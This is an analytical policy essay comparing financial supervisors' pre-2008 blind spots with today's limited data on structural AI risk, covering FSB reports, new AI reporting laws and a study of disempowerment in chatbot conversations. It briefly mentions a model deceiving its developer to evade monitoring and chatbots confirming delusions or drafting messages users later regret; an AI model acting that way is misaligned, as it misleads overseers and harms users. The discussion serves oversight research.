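Two cases picked in hindsight cannot show how often this happens, and some measures may stay useful for decades. But Acharya and colleagues found the same pattern statistically. A bank's conduit exposure was only weakly related to its ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, which banks had to keep up, but clearly related to its leverage ratio, which banks were not managing in the same way. A supervisor who ranked banks by the risk-weighted ratio would have had trouble picking out the most exposed ones.

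Eichner and colleagues propose that analysts use broad statistics to spot anomalies, then gather specialized data to investigate them. In 2004, for example, the jump in household borrowing might have led analysts to examine mortgage contracts. This approach depends on someone deciding that an anomaly deserves a closer look. Eichner and colleagues also accept that better understanding alone would not have averted the crisis, because policymakers would still have had to act.

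### The data gaps since 2009

In April 2009 a working group of the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, to find out what information had been missing. Their report, *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009), made 20 recommendations. These included measuring total borrowing and maturity mismatches across the financial system, tracing the links between the largest global banks, and collecting better figures on credit default swaps (contracts that work like insurance against a borrower's default).

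The IMF and FSB staff wrote that the crisis was "not the result of a lack of proper economic and financial statistics", though gaps in the data had left markets and policymakers unprepared for some of what happened. They added that in some cases users had not known about existing official figures, and they expected new gaps to keep appearing as markets changed. One of their 20 recommendations was to revisit a G22 proposal for a standard form on which large nonbank firms would report their international exposures. The G22 was a grouping of governments from the late 1990s, so at least one of the gaps was already known a decade earlier.

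Nonbanks, meaning hedge funds, money market funds, private lenders and other financial firms that are not banks, remain the weak spot. According to XBRL International's *FSB annual report flags data gaps as nonbank finance risk rises*, they now hold 51% of the world's financial assets, and their positions and borrowing are still unclear to the authorities. In a July 2025 plan, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) sorted the problems into whether data exists, is good enough, gets used and can be shared among authorities. A new task force was to test how much progress was possible by studying hedge funds and others that borrow heavily to trade government bonds, and the FSB (2025) planned to finish a report on that case by mid-2026. Wood (2026) reported in *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* that November that data-sharing rules were hampering work on this market. The market is large,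 with repos backed by government bonds totalling about $16 trillion at the end of 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB warns of financial stability challenges in repo markets* (2026).

Private credit, in which funds lend directly to companies without a bank or a public bond sale, is another example. The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) estimates the market at $1.5 to $2 trillion worldwide. Official data puts banks' credit lines to these funds at about $220 billion, while commercial estimates range from $270 billion to $500 billion (FSB, 2026). Authorities do not agree on what counts as private credit. The EU's reporting system for investment funds has no category for it, lists only each fund's five largest instruments and does not cover what a fund owns indirectly. National authorities also cannot legally share some of their data with the FSB.

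Some of the risks resemble those of the conduits. Banks pay private credit funds to take on the risk of losses on their loans. If another bank lends the fund the money for this, part of the risk may end up back in the banking system, which the FSB calls "circles of risks". Two American companies, First Brands and Tricolor, collapsed in late 2025. Some of the firms that failed around then had borrowed off their balance sheets, so individual lenders could not easily work out how much those firms owed in total. The creditors were in 11 jurisdictions. The losses stayed contained, and the FSB reports no system-wide stress so far, but it notes that some of the connections between lenders became fully apparent only after the defaults.

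Official statistics are slowly catching up with private credit. *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Stefanescu, 2026) described in October how the Federal Reserve is adding the sector to its accounts, the successors of those that Eichner and colleagues examined. A month later, *U.S. Private Credit Vehicles* (Stefanescu, 2026) gave figures for the sector. These vehicles held $1.9 trillion at the end of 2025, up from about $240 billion in 2012, according to EconoTimes' *US private credit vehicles grow to $1.9 trillion in assets, Fed says* (2026). The FSB's estimate for the United States a year earlier was about $1 trillion. Growth explains some of that gap, but differences in definition probably explain more.

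The FSB attributes the growth of private credit partly to tighter bank regulation after 2008, along with low interest rates and demand from private equity firms. To the extent that regulation drove it, this growth fits the pattern Eichner and colleagues described, in which lending moves to where supervisors measure less. Supervisors still have some access to information about private credit because they can question the banks that lend to the funds. But *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box* (Vigna, 2026) points out that the Fed's limited view of these markets is itself a problem for those banks.

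### Whether supervisors only had to ask

A defender of finance's advantages can reply that the missing facts were already on record, since every conduit guarantee was a signed contract and every repo was an entry in a dealer's books. Supervisors also had the authority to look, because the National Bank Act lets federal examiners inspect all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

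The reply is largely right about banks' own exposures. When the agencies set the charge for liquidity guarantees in 2004, they relied on what their examiners had seen inside the banks and expected the rule to affect only about 18 organizations. They could have asked those organizations what their conduits owned without a new law or much expense. Improving the repo figures would also have cost little, since dealers were already filling in forms for the SEC and could have reported gross amounts as well as net ones.

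The reply is weaker for the financial system as a whole. Supervisors' powers depended on the type of firm. Before the crisis, the SEC oversaw the parent companies of the big investment banks, including Bear Stearns, under a program the firms had joined voluntarily. Combining information from different supervisors was even harder. IMF and FSB staff found that confidentiality rules and national laws limited what supervisors could tell one another, which supports Danielsson and Uthemann's point about the law.

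Some of the danger also did not appear in any contract or ledger. Sponsors of SIVs came under pressure to rescue them even where they had no legal duty to, and the flight of lenders raised doubts about the sponsors themselves. An examiner who read every SIV agreement would have concluded that the bank could walk away. Repo contracts listed the collateral and the haircut, but they did not show that lenders would leave anyway on a rumor. Supervisors could have guessed at this by studying earlier panics or asking money market funds what would make them stop lending.

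By the closure test, most of what supervisors could not see before 2008 was a difference in degree. More data, legal power and curiosity would have closed much of the gap, though experience since 2009 suggests that this takes decades and that new gaps open in the meantime. No ledger recorded how lenders would behave in a panic, but that part passes the function test, because a capital requirement protects a bank against a panic whether or not anyone has predicted lenders' behavior.

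The skeptic's first premise, that supervisors in 2006 had a poor view of the financial system as a whole, is correct, and anyone who credits them with a clear one overstates finance's advantage. But the premise supports the skeptic's argument less than it seems to, because the facts supervisors lacked were already recorded, mostly in dollars, at firms that many of them had the right to inspect. To use this as a precedent for AI, the skeptic needs to show that structural AI risk leaves similar records, which an authority could demand if it had the power.

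## What can be seen of structural AI risk today

Before 2008, most of the facts that financial supervisors lacked were already on record somewhere. Among structural AI risks, reliance on shared models comes closest to that situation, because the companies that sell access to a model know who their customers are. There is less evidence about races between developers, and it comes from safety documents that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require. Researchers have also started to count how often people hand decisions to chatbots, but those counts provide little evidence about whether people are losing influence over the economy and the state.

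### Shared models

Finance should be the easiest place to measure reliance on shared models, since supervisors there can already order firms to answer questions. Early in 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked its members how they track AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) concluded that their monitoring was "still at an early stage". Most of the authorities collect some data, usually through surveys, most of which are voluntary. Fewer than half collect it every year, and none more often. The authorities also define AI differently. One that got a very high response rate credited its simple questions, so some of the gaps in the data would be easy to fix.

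The most detailed public figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In 2024, outside suppliers had implemented 33% of the AI uses reported by British financial firms, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all supplier mentions, up from 18%. That fits the warning about a risk monoculture, but mentions don't measure how heavily firms rely on a supplier. A bank that runs its lending on a model counts the same as one that tries the model in a corner of its marketing department. Firms rated only about 16% of the supplier-implemented uses as highly material. They also differ in how they classify a supplier's model that they have modified, with some calling it "third-party" and others "internally developed".

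Supervisors most need to know how many institutions would make the same mistake at the same time. The FSB found that few authorities collect any data on this and that no direct indicator exists. As a stand-in, it suggests counting the institutions that use each popular model. It also points to a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages coincided with changes in trading volume, in the variability of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. Because an outage takes the tool away from everyone at once, a market-wide change gives some idea of how many traders relied on it, without a survey. The method cannot show whether the tool, when it works, leads traders to make the same error.

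The data are coarser outside finance. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) cites a Eurostat survey in which 13% of EU companies outside finance used some form of AI in 2024, up from 8% a year earlier. The share was above 25% in Denmark and Sweden and below 4% in Greece, Hungary and Poland. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau publishes figures on whether firms use AI to produce goods or services and whether they expect to within six months. The risk depends on how many firms use the same AI, which these surveys don't measure.

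Most of the missing information exists. A company that rents out a model over the internet has customer records that show which banks, hospitals and employers depend on it directly. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the main AI developers lie outside the purview of financial supervisors, so a legislature would have to give an authority the right to request these records. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to trace. The Financial Stability Board points out that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, so there may be no seller with a list of users. But supervisors can ask the users, who know what they run.

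By the closure test, the gap for shared models is a matter of degree, and it is smaller than the gap supervisors faced with conduits and repos. Some tools also already pass the function test. For example, a rule requiring every bank to be able to switch to a second supplier would help even if nobody knew the market leader's exact share.

### What the new reporting laws collect

Three laws oblige AI developers to report on the risks of their most powerful models. *California SB 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in an unofficial copy, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) sets out its reporting rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*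 (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office inside the Department of Financial Services will enforce the act and can write further rules. That department also supervises New York's state-chartered banks.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers can follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, gives the deadlines for signatories.

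| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | For signatories, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
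| Other reports | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | For signatories, a safety report before a model goes on the market |

The California and New York laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. In California it is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York uses the same definition. It would not cover a biased model that wrongly turned down a million loan applicants, a race between developers,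 or gradual disempowerment, which involves no single incident.

The laws also don't require most near misses to be reported. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause harm. One type that still requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

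Most of what the states collect will stay with officials. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the states will publish only anonymized totals, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Outside researchers later used Moody's reports to work out which banks stood behind which conduits, but they could not do the same with these filings. Officials may also struggle to check the filings. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, but the contrast with banking is accurate, since bank examiners can go in and read the books.

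The EU law is much broader. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55*, systemic risk includes actual or foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and to "the society as a whole". Developers must assess and reduce such risks at Union level, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 55*. The research center CSET lists four risks that signatories of the Code must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the Code's examples include harm to democratic processes.

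On paper, European law therefore covers all three cases, including the loss of human influence, but each developer assesses its own model. If people lose influence, the cause will probably be the combined effect of many models and of the firms and agencies that adopt them, so each developer could honestly report that its own contribution was small. Microprudential rules had the same weakness before 2008, when a bank could look safe by itself even though the banks together were not. The Commission's AI Office would have to add up the contributions that developers report, but the reports have no common unit.

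### Races between companies and between states

No authority measures racing directly, but SB 53 incidentally creates one useful record. A large developer that materially changes its published safety framework must post the new version within 30 days and justify the change. If it drops a test because a competitor never ran one, it must give that reason or another. Its transparency report for each new model must also summarize how much outside evaluators were involved. An observer could compare these reports over several releases to see whether the evaluators' role was shrinking.

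These documents would show that precautions had weakened but would be poor evidence of why. In the Uber case, investigators learned about the switched-off brake and the pressure on the engineers only after a death gave them reason to look. Better evidence of a race would be how many days a company spent testing each model, whether it overruled its safety staff, and whether it moved a release forward after a rival's announcement. Companies have these records, and a legislature could demand them. Some of the figures would become less informative once companies knew that regulators were watching, as happened with Drexel and unsecured borrowing. A company can lengthen a testing period, for example, without testing more. Even so, among companies under one government, the gap between finance and AI is mostly one of degree.

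No one can issue the demand to states, so each side has to be able to check the other. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Engineers developed a detector that let inspectors tell the two apart by the pattern of neutrons coming from each missile's warheads.

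Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no counterpart to the physical measurements arms inspectors rely on, which experts on both sides can check. No method can reliably show in advance what harm an AI system might do. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations, but their results are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept. AI is also digital, comes from private companies and changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The argument is strongest for a treaty about what military AI systems may do, and weaker for one limiting the size of models anyone may train, because large training runs need physical data centers.

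The neutron detector is still a precedent for closing this sort of gap. Inspectors had no quick way to tell the two missiles apart until researchers developed one. But the engineers knew exactly which difference to detect, and governments have not agreed on what a treaty on military AI would forbid. Until they do, a verified limit fails the function test. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information to reduce mistrust without limiting their weapons. These measures can start before anyone solves the verification problem.

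### How often people hand their judgment to chatbots

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published the most detailed data on how individuals cede judgment to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. No reporting law required the study.

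The study defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are wrong, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts rarely show what somebody truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples are a chatbot that confirms a delusion, a user who lets it decide who is right in a quarrel, and a user who sends a partner whatever message it drafts. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger model graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software then grouped the results into summaries so that the researchers could look for patterns without reading people's chats.

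Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe forms, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of the traffic. There were also signs that harm had already happened. People acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and regretted actions in 0.018%. Some had sent relatives or former partners messages that the chatbot wrote and came back to say "it wasn't me". These last two percentages are probably too low, since most people who regret a message don't return to tell the chatbot.

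The grades are rough. The AI grader came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The paper presents its results as a broad picture, not as precise rates. Its data also cover only Claude, and other chatbots have different users and behave differently.

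The trend over time is even harder to interpret. Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose both overall and within the riskiest subjects, with a sharp increase around June 2025. But people who rate conversations are not typical users. As models improve, fewer people complain about simple failures, so emotional conversations may make up a larger share of those rated. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

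The finding most relevant to structural risk is that users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than to conversations in general. A developer that competes for users and trains its models on their approval might therefore make the problem worse without intending to. The researchers tested part of this idea with a preference model, which developers use in training to score possible answers the way people would. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generated up to 32 answers to each and had the preference model pick one. The share of disempowering answers changed little when the model had more answers to pick from, so on this test the training signal neither encouraged nor discouraged them by much.

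However, the study's definition excludes much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Someone who loses a job to AI, understands what happened and responds in line with their own values does not count as situationally disempowered. The rate of situational disempowerment could therefore fall to zero while people lost most of their influence over the economy and the state. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment is more permanent and structural, and they suggest how the two might connect. If people who let AI make their value judgments work faster than people who don't, competition will favor them, and a growing share of important work will express values that no human holds. That is plausible, but the study has no data on it.

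### Whether influence is a quantity

Kulveit and colleagues suggested indicators for each area where they expect people to lose influence. For the economy, they proposed tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision, in addition to labor's share of national income. For culture, they proposed measuring how much widely consumed content comes from AI and how common and deep people's relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggested tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still follow it. They also suggested measuring AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services, and how well democratic processes still change outcomes. Their research priorities include distinguishing useful assistance from the displacement of human influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which the loss is hard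 to reverse.

Several of these indicators are easy to count, and statisticians have published labor's share of income for decades. But a count can stay the same while the harm grows. For example, a company whose directors approve everything an AI recommends would report that people make all its decisions. The last political indicator is closest to the harm, but it depends on whether the outcome would have been different if people had wanted something else. Political scientists study this by comparing opinion polls with the laws that follow. This is difficult and the results are open to dispute, but it shows that influence can be measured to some extent.

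Nobody can be sure which indicators matter without knowing how people would lose influence. Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios extend current trends and leave out social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people and institutions shape what a technology does. One of these is interpretation, as when a rumor starts a bank run. Similarly, a published index showing that people were losing influence to AI might lead them to organize and prevent that outcome, or it might persuade them that resistance was pointless. Any measure of influence would have to allow for people's reactions to it, as measures of bank safety do.

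*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that AI systems steer attention toward dramatic short-term problems, and governments devote their money and experts to those. The offices that plan for the long term decline, officials find it easier to let AI decide, and eventually nobody has the skill to challenge its decisions. Sahoo modeled this process with equations and simulated it. Without countermeasures, human capacity in the simulations fell too far to recover within 15 to 20 years. Standard countermeasures, such as letting people contest decisions, delayed that to 25 to 35 years.

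The simulation makes the argument clearer but provides no evidence about dates, because the years it produces follow from the equations and the values Sahoo chose for them. The central variable, the capacity of human institutions, has no established unit, so no one can look up its current level or say how far that is from the threshold. Jedlička's complaint about one-sided feedback also applies here, since the model's main loops all push in the same direction.

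### Would a measure come later, as it did in finance?

Skeptics can fairly reply that finance had no agreed measure of systemic risk before 2008 either. The two best-known measures are CoVaR and SRISK. CoVaR, which the economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier first circulated in 2008, estimates how much worse the financial system's potential losses become when a particular institution is in distress. SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed in the years after the crisis, estimates how much capital a firm would lack if the stock market fell steeply for several months. Regulators designed their main reforms without relying on either.

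The parallel holds for timing, but it breaks down over what economists had to work with. Suppose a bank owes $920 million, its shares are worth $80 million and it should have capital equal to 8% of its assets. Past trading suggests that its shares would lose half their value in a crash. After the crash the shares would be worth $40 million, which makes the bank's assets $960 million and the capital it needs $76.8 million. It would be $36.8 million short, and that is its SRISK. In symbols, with debt D, share value E, required ratio k and expected fall L:

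SRISK = kD − (1 − k)(1 − L)E

Every number in that formula was available in 2006. The debt was in the bank's accounts, and the rest came from stock prices that exchanges had recorded for decades. CoVaR also uses market prices. Economists had the data before they had the idea for the measure, so they could later calculate it for past years and check whether it would have identified the firms that got into trouble. People's influence over their government or culture has no market price. Wages are the closest equivalent, but they cover only economic influence.

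Still, market prices gave finance less of an advantage than this suggests. They reflect what investors believe, and in 2006 investors were calm. Risk measures built on prices tend to be lowest during a boom, while the danger is growing, which is why Adrian and Brunnermeier added a forward-looking version of CoVaR. A supervisor with SRISK in 2006 would have had a useful ranking of banks by risk but a poor sense of when a crisis would come.

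The skeptic's parallel with finance works well for shared models, because the idea behind CoVaR can be applied without prices. CoVaR measures how the system does given that one part is failing, and the equivalent for AI is how often one model errs given that another has. Suppose two lenders use models that each wrongly reject 5% of sound applicants. Both lenders will reject one sound applicant in 400 if the models' errors are independent, and one in 20 if the errors are identical. Researchers can estimate where real models fall between those extremes by giving them the same applications, provided they know which applicants were sound.

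The closure test is inconclusive for gradual disempowerment. More money and access would improve the figures on labor income, AI's part in official decisions and dependence on chatbots, but it is unknown whether any combination of them would track the loss of human influence. That is a reason to doubt that the loss can be measured, though under the precedent test the lack of a measure today doesn't prove that none can exist. Timing is a bigger concern if Kulveit and colleagues are right that the loss may become irreversible, because a measure developed after that point would be of little use.

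The result of the function test depends on the tool. A rule that tightened automatically when human influence fell below a threshold cannot work today, because nobody can measure that influence or say where the threshold should be. But Sahoo also proposes constitutionally protected budgets for institutions that plan ahead and a requirement that people themselves deliberate over certain major decisions, and neither needs a measure of influence.

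## How many past crises there are to learn from

Overseers who cannot measure a danger directly may still learn about it from past failures. Before 2008, economists who combined the records of many countries had dozens of banking crises to study, and by 2002 they had found a useful warning sign in them. The skeptical argument's second premise, that supervisors had few comparable crises to learn from, is true only within a single country, where a banking crisis happens roughly once in a generation. For structural AI risk, there are few past failures to learn from involving shared models and races, and none involving gradual disempowerment.

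### Counting banking crises

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity* (2010) lists the banking crises in its member countries from 1985 to 2009, using two sources. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff counted 34, and Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia counted 24. The list covers 25 countries over 25 years, or 625 country-years, so the counts give yearly frequencies of 5.4% and 3.8% per country. The committee used the same method but printed 5.2% and 3.6%, which would fit a list of 26 or 27 countries. It concluded that a country has a crisis about once every 20 to 25 years.

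The two teams' counts differ because "crisis" has no sharp definition. Reinhart and Rogoff count British crises in 1991, 1995 and 2007, while Laeven and Valencia count only 2007. Some studies include Canada in 1983, when two small banks failed, though experts at the Bank of Canada do not consider that a systemic crisis.

Nine of the crises on each list began in 2007 or 2008, so a supervisor in 2006 had 25 earlier ones to study on the longer list and 15 on the shorter. Most were in emerging economies. The G10, a group of eleven rich countries, had six on the longer list and three on the shorter. Those three were the American savings and loan crisis, which Laeven and Valencia date to 1988, and the crises in Sweden in 1991 and Japan in 1997.

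Any one country had even fewer crises to learn from. At the committee's average crisis rate of 4.5% a year, an official has about a one-in-four chance of working for 30 years without seeing one at home. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, put the frequency at one year in 43 for a typical member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which raises that chance to about one in two.

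### Pooling crises across countries

Economists get around the shortage of crises by pooling: they treat each year in each country as an observation of the same process. The flood engineers who borrowed readings from similar rivers did much the same. The Basel Committee explained that crises are too rare for precise estimates without pooling, but that pooling is appropriate only to the extent that the countries and the causes of their crises are alike.

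The committee estimated the cost of a crisis by pooling studies. The median loss is 19% of one year's output in studies that assume the economy eventually returns to its old path, and 158% in studies that allow for permanent damage. Across all comparable studies the median is 63%, so cutting the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point would be worth about 0.63% of output a year. More crises would not fully settle the disagreement, because a long slump may have causes other than the crisis.

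Karim's 2013 conference slides, *Developing Financial Stress Indices*, test whether regions are alike enough to pool. In eight Latin American countries, low bank capital tended to come before a crisis. In six Asian countries, capital made no clear difference, but a weak balance of trade and income with the rest of the world did. A statistical test rejected a single model for both regions. But the sample had only 14 Latin American and nine Asian crises, and two of the nine are listed with Mexico's name and dates where Malaysia's should be. That may be a slip in the slides, but it leaves the comparison in doubt.

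Pooling data across countries also overstates the number of independent crises when one shock hits many countries. The nine crises of 2007–08 stemmed in large part from the same American mortgages, so for studying causes they are closer to one event than to nine.

The committee had the least evidence on whether countries with better-capitalized banks have milder crises. It had usable data on only ten. Lower capital was associated with larger losses of output, but the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. The committee therefore assumed that capital does not make crises milder and counted only its effect on how often they happen. Despite the missing evidence, it could still make a more cautious estimate, in which the benefits of higher capital exceeded the costs over a wide range.

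The committee could also estimate the frequency of crises with methods that depend less on history. Some of its models treated banks like loans in a portfolio and used market prices to estimate how likely several were to fail together. Another model, from the Bank of Canada, simulated severe economic shocks and tracked losses as they spread from bank to bank.

Even a single crisis can teach a lot if it hits some places and spares others. The committee cites a study by Ramirez of the American banking crisis of the 1890s, when many banks failed in Nebraska and none in West Virginia. After controlling for other factors, Ramirez found that Nebraska's economy grew about 1% a year more slowly than West Virginia's from 1900 to 1930.

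### The credit-to-GDP gap as a warning sign

The best-known product of this record is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is how far a country's ratio of credit to output is from its long-run trend. If households and companies owe 150% of a year's output and the trend is 138%, the gap is 12 percentage points. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) tested it in 2002 on 34 countries, 27 of which had a total of 38 crises between 1970 and 1999. A gap above 4 points appeared in the year of the crisis or the year before in 79% of cases, and gave a false alarm about 18% of the time.

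Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared the gap with 14 other possible indicators of a crisis, including GDP growth, property prices, bank profits and the cost of insuring against a bank's default. They calculated each trend using only earlier data, because a regulator would not have had later data. They counted a warning as correct if a crisis followed within three years. Among the indicators that caught at least two-thirds of crises, they looked for the lowest ratio of false alarms to hits.

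The gap won. They could test it on 36 crises, with these results:

| Gap that triggers a warning | Crises caught | False alarms, as a share of non-crisis dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 89% | 38% |
| 4 points | 83% | 29% |
| 6 points | 75% | 21% |
| 8 points | 69% | 16% |
| 10 points | 67% | 11% |
| 12 points | 53% | 8% |

At 10 points, the ratio of false alarms to hits is 11 to 67, or about 16%. The ratio for the next-best indicator, the difference between credit growth and GDP growth, was 23%.

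Even with an 11% false-alarm rate, at best half of the gap's warnings would come true, because most countries are not about to have a crisis. If 13 countries out of 100 will have one within three years, which is roughly what a 4.5% yearly chance implies, the gap would flag at most nine of them, along with about ten of the other 87. Drehmann and colleagues add that some false alarms were useful, because the crisis came after more than three years or because governments stepped in to prevent one. They still conclude that regulators need to use judgment alongside the gap.

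The gap's performance also depended partly on Drehmann and colleagues' assumption that credit cycles last four times as long as ordinary business cycles, which they thought fitted a record with a crisis every 20 to 25 years. When they assumed that the two cycles were equally long, the gap caught 69% of crises but gave false alarms on 21% of non-crisis dates. The market prices they tested covered four crises at most, three of them in 2007, and they warned readers not to rely on those results. Detken, Weeken and colleagues (2014), in *Operationalising the countercyclical capital buffer*, found the gap to be the best single indicator for the European Union as a whole, but it performed poorly in some countries, and there was little data on the formerly communist ones. They also chose their thresholds using the same crises on which they measured success, which tends to make an indicator look better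 than it is.

A harder test is whether the method would have worked on a crisis its designers had not yet seen. Karim's slides show a comparison in which a BIS indicator signaled only three of nine crises in 2008 and missed the one in the United States. That result would count seriously against learning from past crises, but other evidence contradicts it. Borio and Drehmann, in *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2009), found that indicators developed in earlier work had signaled trouble in several banking systems, including the American one. In late 2008, BIS economists had calculated that the American warning switched on in 2001 using one house price index and in 2005 using another.

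The slides do not show how Karim scored the indicator, but they mention a one-year forecasting horizon. The BIS indicator required high credit together with high property or share prices. Drehmann and colleagues found that property prices usually fall well before a crisis begins, so a combined warning could have switched off too early to count, though this is only a possible explanation. The comparison also favored a rival model by Barrell and others, with whom Karim has worked. The gap failed more clearly in Germany and Switzerland, whose banks lost money on foreign loans while domestic credit looked normal.

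Simpler methods also did well. Beutel (2018) found that conventional statistical models would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis for many countries from earlier data alone, mainly from credit booms, rising asset prices and external imbalances. According to Davis and Karim (2020), in *Early Warning Systems for Banking Crises*, economists developed these models mainly after the Asian crises of 1997. So anyone who trusted the method could have had a warning in 2006, though not one that showed when the crisis would come or that conduits would be involved.

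### Whether each crisis is too different to learn from

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that regulators can learn what they most need to know from such a record. They accept that crises share basic causes, such as heavy borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and complexity that leaves firms unsure whom to trust. But regulators have to write rules about details, and the details change. They think it was practically impossible to spot the danger of subprime mortgages in advance, because supervisors face a nearly endless number of possible warnings, most of them false. Danielsson says there is ample data for catching fraud, but data on global systemic crises is very rare or does not exist.

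If one year in 43 is a crisis year, about 98% of a country's yearly figures describe non-crisis years. Recording every transaction adds an enormous amount of data but no more crises to learn from.

Their argument that crises must be unique is weaker. They call it almost self-evident, because supervisors would have prevented a crisis whose details they had seen before. That assumes supervisors act on what they know. In 2004 the American agencies described how conduits could leave banks holding bad assets, but they still set a low capital charge. The danger was not entirely new either. Barrell, Davis and colleagues found in *Off-Balance Sheet Exposures and Banking Crises in OECD Countries* that a rough measure of banks' off-balance-sheet business helped predict crises across 14 countries, even when they left out the most crisis-prone ones.

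Much of the disagreement comes from people having different tools in mind. To write a rule about one kind of mortgage security, regulators need to know that the security is dangerous. To require a reserve against losses from any source, they only need evidence that lending booms often end badly, and dozens of crises provide it. The skeptic's second premise therefore holds for crises of one type or in one country, but not for banking crises in general. This makes the precedent less encouraging for AI, because the people who built finance's tools had more crises to learn from than the premise suggests.

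### What could stand in for a crisis record in AI

Industries with rare disasters often study near misses. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have reported close calls to a confidential system run by NASA, so researchers don't have to wait for crashes. A useful record also has to include the times when nothing went wrong. Drehmann and colleagues could calculate a false-alarm rate only because they had credit figures for calm years.

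The record of crises involving shared models is thin, but some cases that didn't involve language models are useful comparisons. In October 1987, many large investors were following similar "portfolio insurance" strategies, which required them to sell as prices fell. The US stock market lost more than a fifth of its value in one day, though economists dispute how much of the fall these strategies caused. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. In both cases, many organizations that thought of themselves as separate depended on the same method or supplier.

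A few years of using shared AI models without a serious failure would be weak evidence that they are safe. If the yearly chance of such a failure were 20%, four years would pass without one about 41% of the time. Researchers can produce much of the missing evidence by testing models for shared errors as often as needed. In this respect AI is easier to study than banking, where researchers can't stage panics.

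Such tests would not show how people behave once a failure becomes public, and that behavior is what turns a bad loan into a run. Incident reports could help show it if legislatures widened the California and New York laws to cover such failures, so under the closure test the gap is a difference of degree.

The record on races is also thin, and it is harder to learn from. States have run many arms races, but political scientists have compared them for decades without agreeing on whether they make war more likely. Grouping them with AI races is risky because battleships took years to build in shipyards that rivals could watch, whereas a company can shorten a safety test without anyone outside noticing. The Uber crash is a closer comparison, since competition was part of the cause.

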